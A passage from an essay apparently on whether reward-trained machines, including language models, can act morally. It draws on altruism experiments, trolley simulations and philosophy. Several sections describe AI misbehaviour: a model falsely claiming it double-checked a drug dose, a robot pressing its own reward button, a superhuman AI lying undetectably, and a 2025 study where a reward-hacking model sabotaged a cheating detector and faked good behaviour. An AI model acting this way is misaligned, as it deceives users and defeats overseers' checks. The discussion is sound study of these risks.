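Coupling gives the possessor a reason to pass food to its partner. In their formula, low energy is about 3.00 away from the set point and high energy about 0.05, a difference of 2.94. Suppose the possessor's energy is high and its partner's is low. If the possessor passes the food, it runs a 0.1 risk of dropping to low energy, an expected loss of 0.29 on the next step. Without coupling, it gains nothing in return, so eating is better, even if it can see that its partner is hungry. With coupling, its partner's recovery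 is worth half of 2.94, or 1.47, to the possessor, so passing the food leaves it about 1.18 ahead.

The agents learned to behave as this predicts. Possessors without coupling rarely passed food, whether or not they could see their partner's energy. Those with coupling kept both agents alive for long stretches. When they couldn't see their partner's energy, they passed food often and indiscriminately. When they could, they passed it more selectively, when their partner's energy was low.

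A selfish possessor lets its partner starve, even though this ends the simulation for both, because its reward comes from getting closer to its set point. Once its energy is high, living longer brings it no more reward. These agents have needs but nothing like a wish to go on living.

The same pattern appeared when the possessor had to fetch food and carry it along a row of squares, and when both agents could move on a plane. On the plane, an agent whose energy fell too low could not move until the other fed it. In one recorded sequence, an agent collected food, returned to its stranded partner and fed it so that it could move again.

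Real animals can't read each other's energy levels, so Yoshida and Man also tried a version in which the possessor had to infer its partner's. Each agent displayed an "expression", five numbers that a fixed formula, the same for both agents, produced from its energy level. The possessor learned to infer its own energy from its own expression, then applied this to its partner's expression. The table shows how many steps both agents survived on average in the row of squares, with and without this training.

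| What the possessor had | Trained to read expressions | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| An estimate of its partner's energy | 342 | 295 |
| Needs coupled to that estimate | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,812 | 1,182 |

An agent that starts at its set point and never eats runs out of energy after about 333 steps, so possessors that only estimated their partner's energy did about as well as if they had given it nothing. The untrained possessors in the lower rows are harder to explain, because they kept their partners alive several times longer than possessors without coupling did, even though they could not read their partners' expressions properly. Yoshida and Man say this needs further study. The averages also varied a lot between runs (the margin of error on the 1,182 is 791), so the exact differences in the lower two rows are uncertain.

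The experiment supports one part of the feedback account: an agent that learns from its own needs can come to help another if the other's distress also punishes it. It does not show how this coupling could arise, since Yoshida and Man built it in and chose its strength. A possessor also had no action that would make its partner's hunger punish it less, whereas the man with the grieving friend could put on a film. If such an action had been available and had taken less effort than carrying food across the grid, the same learning rule would have favoured it.

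### Trolleys on a grid

In *MoralityGym*, Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026) built 98 simulated dilemmas, mostly variations on the trolley problem, to compare how well different learners follow a ranking of moral norms. In each, a robot on a grid has to reach a goal while trolleys threaten people, animals or other robots. The robot can move, stay still, pull levers or push whoever is next to it.

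In one scenario, a trolley is heading for five people. The robot can let it run, divert it to a track where it will kill three, or push a bystander into its path, which kills only him. Suppose there are two norms, to avoid killing by pushing and to keep deaths low. Each has a score between 0 and 1, and the score for keeping deaths low is 1 minus a fifth of the number who die. To make one norm take priority, Rosen and colleagues give it a much larger weight, here 200 against 1, and divide the weighted total by 201.

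| Choice | Deaths | Score if not pushing comes first | Score if fewer deaths come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

This imitates a strict priority with a single number, which works because the scores are bounded. A perfect score on the lower norm adds only 1, while an improvement of 0.01 on the higher norm adds 2. A gain on the lower norm can still outweigh a smaller improvement on the higher one. The method also shrinks differences on lower-ranked norms. When the norm against pushing ranks first, a robot that lets the five people die scores only 0.002 less than one that pulls the lever, which saves all five but kills the three on the other track.

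Rosen and colleagues tested several learners with four rankings of norms. One learner got only the task reward, which was 100 for reaching the goal, minus 1 for each step and minus 100 if the robot itself got hurt. Another got that reward minus the moral cost of its acts. A third, the more successful of two learners with constraints, maximised the task reward within a limit on moral cost. The researchers compared these learners with a robot that acted at random.

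| Scenario, with the norm ranked first | Task reward only | Moral cost subtracted | Limit on moral cost | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lever; fewest human deaths | 0.037 | 0.935 | 0.890 | 0.297 |
| Complex track with levers; fewest human deaths | 0.042 | 0.786 | 0.470 | 0.051 |
| Push or lever; no direct harm to people | 0.413 | 0.931 | 0.704 | 0.467 |
| Push, lever or self-sacrifice; no direct harm to people | 0.192 | 0.996 | 0.849 | 0.955 |

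Rosen and colleagues report scores for 14 combinations of scenario and ranking. The robot with only a task reward scored below the random one in 12 of them. It had learned to reach its goal quickly and avoid trolleys, and saving people takes time. The robot that subtracted moral costs had the highest score in all 14. It tended to put the norms about people ahead of its own safety.

So the learner with one combined number did better than the learners with a separate limit, despite the objections to single numbers. This does not contradict Abel and colleagues, because Rosen and colleagues had chosen norms that a weighted sum can rank, and experts had set how heavily moral penalties counted against the task. The random robot's 0.955 is a reason to be cautious about the scores, since a robot that rarely manages to push anyone will do well on a norm against pushing without having learned anything.

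The scores also depend on how the norms are ranked, and *MoralityGym* does not try to settle which ranking is correct. Pushing the bystander is nearly the worst choice under one ranking and the best available under the other. Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that a strict ranking leaves out tragic dilemmas, in which two norms conflict and neither takes priority.

### Ratings and written principles

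Language models are a different case, because nobody writes down the reward for each act. As in the method described earlier, people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict their choices. In the usual formula, if the reward model scores two answers a and b, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first is

1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If 75 raters out of 100 prefer the first answer, its score has to be about 1.1 higher than the second's to match their preferences. If the raters split evenly, the scores have to be equal. An even split can occur because none of the raters cares which answer the model gives, or because half of them think the first answer is cruel and the other half think the second is cowardly. The scores are equal in both cases, so they can't be used to distinguish indifference from deep disagreement.

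Developers can also replace some of the human ratings with the choices of a language model, which compares two answers using a written principle, such as preferring the less harmful one. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced this method in 2022 as constitutional AI. It also had the model criticise and rewrite its own answers using such principles, then trained it on the improved versions. This second technique is closer to instruction by example than to reward. When principles do shape the reward, their effect depends on how a model interprets them, which could differ from one model to another.

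A language model also has less to learn from reward than a newborn does. Before its responses are rated, it has learned to predict vast amounts of human writing, including novels, sermons and arguments about right and wrong, so it can already complete a sentence about why hitting is wrong. Ratings make some of the responses it could already give more likely and others less likely. Such a model is therefore a poor test of whether reward alone could produce moral evaluations from a few basic drives, because much of the content of its evaluations came from people who already had moral views.

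Ratings are most like the approval of other people, but they differ from a drive for approval in two ways. A frown punishes a boy only if something in him makes frowns unpleasant, whereas a score rewards the model because the training process defines it as the reward. The score also does not depend on any need of the model's own. A thirsty animal gets less reward from its third drink than from its first, but a helpful answer can earn the same score however many the model has already given.

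A drive also keeps working for as long as the animal lives. Most language models get their ratings during training and then answer the public with fixed settings, so a good answer after release brings no reward and doesn't change the model. The feedback account therefore avoids a problem with these models that it has with people. On that account, Ruth's promise should have lost its value after years of unrewarded visits to the roses. But a released model's tendency to answer honestly won't fade after years without reward, because the model is no longer learning from the results.

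The last difference is in what earns the reward. In Yoshida and Man's simulation, a possessor with direct access to its partner's energy got reward only if the partner really recovered, whereas a rater usually sees only the answer. Suppose a nurse asks a model to work out a dose, and it replies that it has checked the figure twice when it hasn't. If the answer looks careful, she may rate it above an honest one in which the model admits the figure needs checking. A reward model trained on such ratings will then give high scores to claims of having checked.

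Knoks and Slavkovik mention two further problems with human feedback that other researchers have raised. A machine may behave worse in new surroundings than in training, and if someone asks it to justify a decision, the only true answer may be that the decision maximised its reward. A language model can produce other reasons for almost anything, but if raters reward explanations that sound convincing, it may learn to give those whether or not they describe how it reached its decision.

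## Whether a creature shaped by reward acts for the reward

A language model that falsely claims to have checked a dose may have earned high ratings for such claims in training, but that alone would not show that it makes them in order to get high ratings. People have long suspected one another of acting for reward. In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), the American psychologist Daniel Batson quotes La Rochefoucauld, a seventeenth-century French writer, who called even the most disinterested love "a kind of bargain".

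Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, report that psychologists long assumed that people who help others ultimately do so to benefit themselves. That assumption follows from psychological egoism, the view that people always ultimately aim at their own good. May (2011), in *Psychological Egoism*, imagines a woman, Pam, who risks her life to save Jim from a burning building. An egoist has to say that Pam was ultimately trying to benefit herself, whether or not she knew it.

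The feedback account seems to give egoists a short argument.

1. People learn to behave morally because moral behavior was rewarded.
2. Whatever people learn through reward, they do for the sake of reward.
3. So people behave morally for the sake of reward.

The first premise is close to the feedback account. The second is doubtful because "for the sake of reward" could describe either how someone came to act in a certain way or her *aim*, meaning what she is trying to bring about. A woman might look both ways before crossing the road because her father praised her for it when she was four. His praise explains how she got the habit, but her aim is to avoid getting run over, and she may not have thought about the praise for forty years.

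### Wanting a brother to have his share

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* states the dispute over altruism in terms of ultimate desires. If you want an espresso and believe the best place to get one is a bar on Main Street, you will want to go to Main Street. The desire to go there is instrumental, because you have it only to satisfy your desire for an espresso. An ultimate desire is one you don't have merely as a means to satisfy another. Egoists hold that all ultimate desires are self-interested, while defenders of altruism hold that some are for another person's well-being.

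Reinforcement can produce a desire without making it instrumental, that is, a desire for something only as a means to something else. Suppose Leo's parents praised him whenever he left half the cake for his little brother, and by ten he wants his brother to have half. If he wants this only because he expects praise, he should stop wanting it when he learns that his parents will never find out. If he still wants it, the desire is not instrumental, even though praise produced it. So the second premise is true only if people who learn through reward always keep reward as their aim.

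The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz accept that a desire like Leo's is altruistic, but they call it "non-classically" altruistic. In their view, learning by reward, which even sea slugs do, evolved to benefit the learner, so a desire acquired that way has a taint of egoism. This seems a reasonable way to classify desires by their origins, but how Leo acquired the desire doesn't make it any less about his brother.

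Some helping may have no ultimate aim. Filip Gęsiarz and Molly Crockett argue that people sometimes help from habit, because helping has been rewarded in the past, or from innate dispositions that were advantageous in the evolutionary past. A man who holds doors open without thinking may not be trying to benefit either himself or the person behind him. If all helping were like this, egoism and altruism would both be false.

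### Butler on satisfaction

The English clergyman Joseph Butler made the classic reply to egoism in his sermons of 1726. Egoists had observed that people get satisfaction from helping others and concluded that they help in order to get it. Butler answered that satisfaction usually depends on already wanting something else. A football supporter is delighted when her team wins because she wanted it to win. Someone who wanted only the delight and didn't care about the result would not get it.

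In-Mind's *Altruism*, an article on the psychology of helping, applies a similar distinction to the benefits to the helper. Defenders of altruism accept that people who help someone they feel for may relieve their own distress, avoid blame and win praise, but they regard these benefits as unintended consequences rather than the goal.

Some pleasures do not depend on wanting anything else. This exception to Butler's argument matters for the feedback account. A newborn who tastes something sweet for the first time enjoys it without having wanted it, because an unlearned drive makes sweetness rewarding. The baby may then come to want sweet things for the pleasure they bring, so it is possible to aim at pleasure directly.

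The supporter may have taken up football for the excitement, as an egoist could also say, but once she cares about the team, she can want it to win a match that she will miss because she will be under anaesthetic. Butler's argument therefore removes a common reason for thinking that everyone helps for the sake of satisfaction, though it does not show that nobody does. We cannot tell what Pam was trying to do from how wonderful she felt after saving Jim.

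Butler also pointed out that people sometimes act against their own interests for reasons other than kindness. A man who ruins himself to get revenge wants his enemy to suffer. This desire is not self-interested, so it counts against egoism.

### Pizza and trash

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner rejects the second premise for machines, though many researchers assume that a program trained by reward will end up trying to get reward. He argues that reward strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, and that these are usually about something other than reward. Suppose you go out for pizza with friends and the first bite is rewarding. You become more likely to repeat the decisions that got you there, such as walking to the nearby pizza shop. If you never thought about your reward signal, the reward had no such thought to strengthen.

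In another of his examples, a trainer presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a bin. Later the robot discovers what the button does. It could press the button itself, but Turner sees no reason to expect this, because the training has strengthened decisions about trash. The robot may even have a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would make the robot more inclined to press it again and less inclined to put away trash. Turner thinks people often avoid artificial sources of reward for a similar reason, since these would make them stop caring about what they care about now.

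Turner points out that selecting the programs that get the most reward does not favour programs that want reward over programs that pursue something that always accompanies it. If the goal in every training room is also the only red object, training favours programs that go to red objects as much as programs that seek reward. Similarly, natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet few people make this their main aim.

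Theorems like the one about Q-learning don't settle the matter either, because they assume the learner keeps trying every action in every situation, and no real learner does. Cocaine might be extremely rewarding to a man who has never taken it, but that reward can't have shaped him.

In a note added in 2023, Turner limited his argument to methods that adjust a program's behavior directly, without planning. A program that calculates how much reward each option would bring and picks the highest is choosing by predicted reward, and critics have objected that such programs are important exceptions. Turner also acknowledged in 2025 that language models may already have picked up thoughts about reward from text, and that training by reward could then strengthen those thoughts. He gives good reasons to reject the second premise as a general rule, but some learners may still come to aim at reward.

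Suppose a trainer called Hana watches Turner's robot clear a room and rewards it every time. Suppose also that clearing trash takes some effort and that nobody checks the room afterwards. The table shows what the robot would do if it planned for each of three aims.

| The robot's aim | Hana is watching | Hana has left for good | Hana is watching, but the robot can reach the button |
|---|---|---|---|
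| Trash in the bin | Clears the trash | Clears the trash | Clears the trash |
| Hana's approval | Clears the trash | Leaves the trash | Clears the trash |
| Button presses | Clears the trash | Leaves the trash | Presses the button |

All three aims earn the same reward in training, so Hana could not tell which one the robot has, even from a complete record of its rewards. She would have to put it in a situation where the aims lead to different behavior. Psychologists have tried to do this with people who help others.

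### Taking Elaine's place

Batson and his colleagues wanted to know whether people who feel for someone in trouble help for that person's sake or to relieve their own distress. In a 1981 experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, students watched what they thought was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks while she worked on a task. Elaine was an actress, and the broadcast was recorded. After two trials she explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to mild shocks. The experimenter then asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place.

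Some students could leave at once if they refused, while others would have to watch eight more trials. The experimenters also varied how much the students felt for Elaine by showing them a questionnaire she had supposedly filled in, with values and interests either very like or very unlike their own.

Students could relieve their own distress by leaving, like the man who watched a film to take his mind off his grieving friend, but leaving would not stop Elaine's suffering. If they mainly wanted relief for themselves, they should help less when they could simply leave. The table shows how many agreed to take the shocks.

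| | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed unlike them (low empathy) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed like them (high empathy) | 91% | 82% |

Students with low empathy behaved as if they wanted relief, while those with high empathy helped about equally often whether or not they could leave. Each group had only eleven students, so the difference between 91% and 82% is one person. But In-Mind reports that more than half a dozen experiments have used this logic, and in all of them people with low empathy helped less when they could easily escape.

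When the shocks were "clearly painful but not harmful", even students with high empathy helped less if they could leave. Batson's explanation is that they wanted to help Elaine but wanted even more to avoid the pain. This is plausible, since a desire can be ultimate without being a person's strongest. But it means his hypothesis could have fitted either result, so this experiment does little to support it.

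Leaving the room might not end a student's distress. If she felt strongly for Elaine, she may have expected to keep thinking about her on the way home, so taking the shocks was the only way to get relief. E. L. Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easily people expected to stop thinking about the victim. Empathy was still associated with helping when people expected this to be easy. This result makes the distress explanation much less convincing, at least for situations like these.

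Or helpers may look forward to sharing the victim's joy. *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991) describes three experiments that tested this. In the first, people had a chance to help a young woman, and only some of them expected to hear afterwards whether she had improved. If they wanted to share her joy, those who expected no news should have had less reason to help. In the other two, people learned that someone in need had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of having improved, and then chose whether to hear about her. People who wanted to share her joy should have been keener to hear when good news was more likely. None of the three experiments produced the results this explanation predicts.

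Robert Cialdini and colleagues suggested in 1997 that people help when they feel at one with the victim, so that in a sense they are helping themselves. They measured this feeling by asking people to pick the pair of overlapping circles that best represented themselves and the other person, and to say how readily they would use the word "we". But a student who picks two circles that almost coincide still knows that the victim is someone else. Saving for your old age is self-interested because you will be the one who benefits, and these measures don't show that helpers think they are the victim.

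Batson's experiments therefore make the best-known selfish explanations less likely. A larger study in 2018, with 680 online participants, also supported the link between empathy and helping, but did not by itself show what the helpers were aiming at. Ruling out selfish aims would still not establish altruism, since a student might take the shocks because she thinks one ought to help. Batson also did not test where his students' concern for others came from. It could be innate or, like Leo's, have grown out of years of praise for kindness.

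### The ring of Gyges

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells of a shepherd, usually called Gyges, who finds a ring that makes him invisible. He uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon suggests that a just man with such a ring would behave no better than an unjust one, because people are just only when they fear the consequences of injustice.

People with different aims can behave alike in ordinary life, and a ring that makes its wearer invisible can expose the difference. Suppose three customers always pay the baker, and then each gets such a ring. Anton paid only to avoid getting caught stealing, so he takes a loaf on the first morning. Bella keeps paying out of habit, without thinking about it. Clara keeps paying because she wants the baker to earn a living, and he needs the money as much as before.

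The first morning is a better test of their aims than the tenth year. By the tenth year, Clara may have seen hundreds of invisible people steal bread, and nobody will have thanked her for paying. If learned values fade without reward, she might come to care less about the baker and start taking loaves herself. That would show that her concern needed reinforcement to last, but not that she had been paying for approval all along.

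In an experiment published in 1986, Jim Fultz, Batson and colleagues tested whether empathy leads people to help even when they think a refusal would stay secret. Students read notes from Janet, a lonely first-year student who hoped to find a friend, and then had an unexpected chance to spend time with her. The experimenters asked some students to imagine how Janet felt and others to concentrate on how she got her message across. In each group, some students thought their decision would be secret because they believed nobody else would read the notes, returned their answers in sealed envelopes and were told that Janet would never hear about the request if they refused. The others knew that both Janet and the experimenter would find out.

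The students who had imagined Janet's feelings offered her more time than the others did, whether or not anyone would know if they refused. If fear of disapproval explained why people with more empathy help more, this difference should have disappeared when refusals were secret. At least some people are therefore more like Clara than Glaucon would have expected.

Even with sealed envelopes, some students may have believed that God wanted them to help and would punish them if they didn't, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. The students also knew what they themselves had chosen. On Byrnes's theory of social rewards, imagining what an admired friend would think can feel punishing even when that friend will never know. This would explain how approval could still affect someone who chose in secret, but it doesn't show whether she was trying to avoid that feeling or trying to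 help Janet.

### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a test for the view that people want only pleasant experiences. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked while you floated in a tank. You could seem to write a great novel or make a friend, and you would believe it was real. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them.

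The test is more relevant to morality if someone else's welfare is at stake. Suppose Irena's son is seriously ill. She can have a doctor cure him, but she will never find out and will worry about him for the rest of her life. Or she can have the doctor leave him ill and give her a drug that makes her believe he is well and forget that she had a choice. If her aim were her own reward, she should take the drug, but many parents would choose the cure.

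An egoist could say that Irena chooses the cure because the thought of abandoning her son is unbearable now, and this may well be true. In one of Byrnes's examples, a man saving for a car already enjoys his pride in the plan, though he seems to be suffering now for a later benefit. Irena may likewise choose whichever plan feels better when she thinks about it. But the plan that feels better is the one in which her son recovers, and it feels better because she cares about him. She can choose the plan that is more pleasant to think about even if she doesn't expect it to bring her the most pleasure.

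People's answers to Nozick's question about the experience machine are an imperfect guide to what they value. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along, many wanted to stay. Some of those who refuse to plug in may simply dislike giving up the life they know.

Whether people act for reward also varies from case to case. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that would reliably choose getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. He suspects that most people, unless they were very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. So the same person could be a reward optimizer about dinner but not about her son, even though reward shaped what she wants in both cases.

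### Too powerful to be caught

Once Gyges became king, he hardly needed the ring. Byrnes has considered a similar problem for future AI systems. He hopes that drives like human sympathy and approval could make such a system decent, but a very powerful machine might not need to worry about what people could do to it. In 2026 he wrote out his doubts as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist.

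The pessimist starts with why Byrnes himself is honest: when he is tempted to lie, he imagines someone catching him and feels ashamed. He imagines this because getting caught is at least possible. A machine far more capable than people could find lies that nobody would ever detect, and imagining getting caught would not deter it from telling them. If it wanted people to admire it, it might even alter their brains so that they did. On this view, approval keeps people decent only when they have roughly equal power and can shame one another.

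The optimist answers that approval also leads people to take pride in being a certain kind of person. Some people care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character. A girl who wants to be worthy of a cartoon hero has no reason to trick him into liking her, since he doesn't exist.

The pessimist replies that such pride may need occasional contact with real people to last. People sometimes behave worse in isolation or with unchecked power. The optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for decades and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed sane and fairly humble. One example is weak evidence, especially since Lee never had absolute power. The optimist also suggests that designers might find out why people need this contact and build a machine that doesn't, but nobody yet knows how.

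Byrnes then examines his own motives. He would hate to be caught in a lie, even by someone who wouldn't mind. Yet disagreeing with people in public hardly bothers him when he is confident that he is right, even though he knows some of them will think less of him. If he only wanted approval, he should feel the reverse. He concludes that he takes pride in being honest and correct, and that this matters more to him than the risk of getting caught.

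Suppose Vera and Walt both tell the truth at work, Vera because she wants to be honest and Walt because he wants people to think he is. If each made a mistake in the accounts that nobody else could find, Walt would keep quiet and Vera would report hers, even if her colleagues then thought she was careless. Fear of exposure would not make Walt like Vera, because he could still lie when he thought it was safe.

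Approval might more easily produce a Walt than a Vera. Suppose a supervisor smiles at a machine in training 100 times, 90 times for honest answers and 10 times for false ones that sounded honest. An aim of sounding honest to the supervisor fits all 100 smiles, while an aim of being honest fits only 90. Byrnes also expects seeming honest to be easier for a machine to learn, because it depends on people's immediate reactions. He therefore prefers to start from a different drive, such as a dislike of confusion, which he thinks can grow into pride in understanding things and explaining them truthfully. He is unsure how this happens even in people.

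Byrnes tentatively concludes that some kinds of pride could survive extreme differences in power, but only under the right conditions. This seems fair, if limited. His introspection gives some reason to think he is more like Vera than Walt, but he has never been in a position where nobody could catch him, so he can't be sure how he would behave.

### What cheating teaches

Researchers can test some of these ideas on language models by choosing what to reward and then observing behavior they did not reward. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to get high scores on programming tasks without doing what the tasks required. They then trained it by rewarding high scores on real programming tasks where such methods worked, and it learned to use them.

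The misconduct spread beyond these tasks. When the researchers asked the model to work on a tool for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool about 12% of the time. In about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, its written reasoning included plans to appear better behaved than it was. It also cooperated with people who had harmful purposes. After further training on ordinary conversations, it behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved on longer tasks with software tools.

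Aiming for high scores could explain the model's sabotage, since the tool might have stopped the cheating. The model's help for people with harmful purposes is harder to explain this way, because it earned no reward in training. The model may instead have learned something broader about how to behave. In human writing, people who cheat often do other bad things, and a model trained on this writing could associate cheating with other bad behavior.

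In one version of the training, the researchers added a line to the model's instructions that presented exploiting the flaws as acceptable. The model still exploited them more than 99% of the time, but its other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. The training rewarded the same acts with or without the line, so reward alone cannot explain the difference. What the model learned seems to have depended on whether those acts counted as cheating, much as what a boy learns from a scolding depends on what he thinks his mother objected to.

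These results come from a single developer, which deliberately gave the model information about the flaws, so they do not show how often such misconduct would arise by accident. They also describe the model's behavior rather than its aims, which even a model's written reasoning may not reveal.

A learner's reward history can make some aims unlikely. If Hana's robot had wanted to scatter trash, it would have earned little reward, and the training would probably have changed it. But the history cannot distinguish between aims that would have earned the same reward, as the table of the robot's three aims shows. Telling those aims apart requires observing the learner in a situation where they lead to different acts, without the learner realising that anyone is watching. Fultz and Batson's sealed envelopes were useful only because the students trusted them. A machine that wanted Hana's approval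 would put the trash in the bin if it suspected that she had left a camera in the room.

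## Acting for moral reasons

According to step (6) of the feedback account, a machine that learned from drives as people do would evaluate and act morally. If Hana's robot puts the trash in the bin only because it suspects a hidden camera, the room still gets clean, but most people think that acting morally depends partly on why someone acts. A *moral reason* is a consideration that makes an act right or wrong, such as that it would hurt someone. So (6) is true only if a machine could act for moral reasons.

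### The honest shopkeeper

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that a child can buy from him as safely as an adult. He does this because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant thought the shopkeeper does the right thing but that his act has no moral worth. If the shopkeeper could overcharge children without anyone noticing, he would have no reason not to.

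Kant said the same about a man who helps people because he enjoys making them happy. His help has moral worth only if he would still give it, out of duty, if grief numbed his sympathy. This is a problem for the feedback account, because sympathy is one of the drives it relies on. The philosopher Barbara Herman explains why sympathy might not be enough. Suppose you see a man struggling at night with a heavy package at the back door of an art museum. Sympathy would lead you to help him even if he were stealing a painting.

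But a sense of duty can also go wrong if someone has learned the wrong duties.

### Huckleberry Finn

Huck, the narrator of Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884), travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Everyone Huck grew up with thought that helping a slave escape was theft. His conscience bothers him until he sets off in a canoe to report Jim. Two armed men looking for runaways stop him and ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck tries to tell the truth but can't, and says the man is white. He tricks them into thinking there is smallpox on the raft, and they leave. He feels bad afterwards because he thinks he has done wrong. Later he writes a letter to Jim's owner, but he remembers how kind Jim has been to him, says "All right, then, I'll go to hell," and tears it up.

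The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that Huck acts for a moral reason without knowing that it is one. On the raft he has come to see Jim as a person like himself, and Jim's being a person is part of what makes it right to help him. Huck would never call this a moral reason, because he believes that morality requires him to turn Jim in.

Paulina Sliwa, another philosopher, thinks that an act has moral worth only if the person knows it is right. Otherwise, he may have done the right thing by luck. If Huck helped Jim only because he liked Jim, he might have turned in a runaway he didn't like.

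How Huck treats other people can help show what moved him. When a mob tars and feathers two swindlers who had sold Jim for forty dollars, Huck feels sorry for them. So he seems to respond to suffering in general, not only to the suffering of people he likes. This makes his help for Jim look less like luck, although someone who pities everybody might also help the thief at the museum.

On Arpaly's account, a machine could act for moral reasons without any beliefs about morality, but on Sliwa's it would also need moral knowledge. Some philosophers think machines cannot meet even Arpaly's condition.

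### A soldier without concern

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) object to weapons that choose their own targets.

1. Whoever decides matters of life and death ought to act for moral reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires attitudes such as belief and desire.
3. Machines have no such attitudes.
4. So machines cannot act for moral reasons, and it is wrong, other things being equal, to let them decide matters of life and death.

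To support (1), they imagine a soldier who is a sociopath. He doesn't enjoy hurting people, but he never sees the harm as a reason not to do something. He joins an army that is defending his country and kills many enemy soldiers. He follows orders and obeys the laws of war, so he kills only people he is allowed to kill. They argue that if it still seems wrong to send him, it is wrong to send a machine for the same reason.

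Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, replies that commanders carry the responsibility in an army, so it may be enough for them to give orders with the right intention. He adds that armies want weapons without moral feelings because such weapons follow orders precisely. This explains why armies might want these weapons, but it doesn't show that they should want them.

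The number of lives lost also matters. Philosophical Disquisitions (2015), the philosopher John Danaher's blog, compares a soldier with sound moral judgment who picks the wrong target 20% of the time with a machine that does so 5% of the time. Over 1,000 attacks, the soldier would hit 200 wrong targets and the machine 50. The soldier's better reasons hardly seem to justify 150 more wrongful attacks. Purves and colleagues accept that a large enough advantage in accuracy could outweigh their objection.

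So premise (1) may be too weak to rule out such weapons. But a good record in choosing targets would not show that the machine, unlike the sociopath, acts for moral reasons. Step (6) depends mainly on premises (2) and (3).

### Judgment without a rule book

Purves and colleagues also argue that machines cannot make moral judgments. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, they reason that a machine could do so only if people could reduce moral judgment to a complete list of principles, and that people cannot. The philosopher John McDowell claimed that however carefully someone wrote such a list, applying it mechanically would seem wrong in some cases. For example, "Keep your promises" needs an exception for emergencies, and then someone has to say what counts as an emergency.

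McDowell may well be right that morality can't be reduced to a list of rules. But Danaher points out that engineers can have a machine infer its own principles from many examples. A child learns to recognise cruelty without being given a definition or a rule, and a language model can often do the same with a story it has never seen.

The argument is a good one against machines that follow a written moral code but has little force against machines that learn. A critic could answer that a trained model still follows a rule, though one too long for anyone to read, because its settings and the text it receives fix how likely each answer is. But the same may be true of a human brain, in which case the objection would count against people too.

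This reply does not refute Purves and colleagues' main argument, because that argument does not depend on machines judging badly. Even a machine that always judged correctly would not act for moral reasons if it had no beliefs or desires.

### What it takes to want something

The best reply to (3) comes from a theory of desire based on reinforcement. People who want something usually try to get it and are pleased when they do. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder argues in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) that these are typical effects of desire, not desire itself. A woman can want her grandfather to have been brave in the war, although she can do nothing about it. On Schroeder's *reward theory*, to desire something is to have a representation of it that drives reward learning. If Nadia wants her friend to win at chess, then seeing or learning that her friend has won contributes to her reward.

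On this theory, Nadia's desire is for her friend to win, not for the reward. Engineers can also use the theory to check whether a machine has desires by looking at what drives its learning, and in particular whether the machine's own representation of something drives it. The table applies this check to several of the machines described earlier.

| Learner | What determines its reward | Does its own representation of another's condition drive its learning? |
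|---|---|---|
| Tennant's kindness agent | Whether it cooperated | No |
| Yoshida and Man's possessor, with needs coupled directly | Its own energy and its partner's actual energy | No, the simulation supplies the number |
| The same possessor, with needs coupled to an estimate | Its own energy and its estimate of its partner's | Yes |
| A language model in training | A score from a separate reward model | No, unless the reward model counts as part of it |
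| A released language model with fixed settings | It gets no reward | No |

If the reward theory is right, a small simulated agent that guesses its partner's energy from five numbers may want its partner to have more energy, but a released language model wants nothing, even when it writes movingly about hunger.

That sounds odd, and it points to two objections. First, the theory may exclude some real desires. Suppose an injury stopped a man from learning by reward, but he still asked for water whenever he was thirsty. We would surely say that he wanted the water. If so, a language model could still have desires even though its settings are fixed. Second, the theory may be too broad, since it implies that a program has a desire if it represents a number and adjusts itself to keep that number high. Schroeder could accept that very simple desires exist, but someone who already doubts that machines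 want anything will take this as a reason to reject his theory.

Even so, Purves and colleagues can no longer treat (3) as obvious. They would have to show that desire requires more than representation and reward learning. They might say that a machine's internal states do not really represent anything. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, answers with a comparison to groups. We say that a company believes its rival will cut prices and wants to cut them first, because the company is organised so that this belief and desire make sense of its behavior. If that is enough for a company to have beliefs and desires, it should be enough for a machine. A critic could reply that a company contains people with their own beliefs.

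### Good will

A sadist wants to hurt people, so wanting something is not enough to make a will good. Arpaly and Schroeder developed the reward theory into an account of moral motivation in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). They hold that good will is a desire for what is right or good, under the right concept and for its own sake (an intrinsic desire), and that people deserve praise when they do the right thing because of such a desire.

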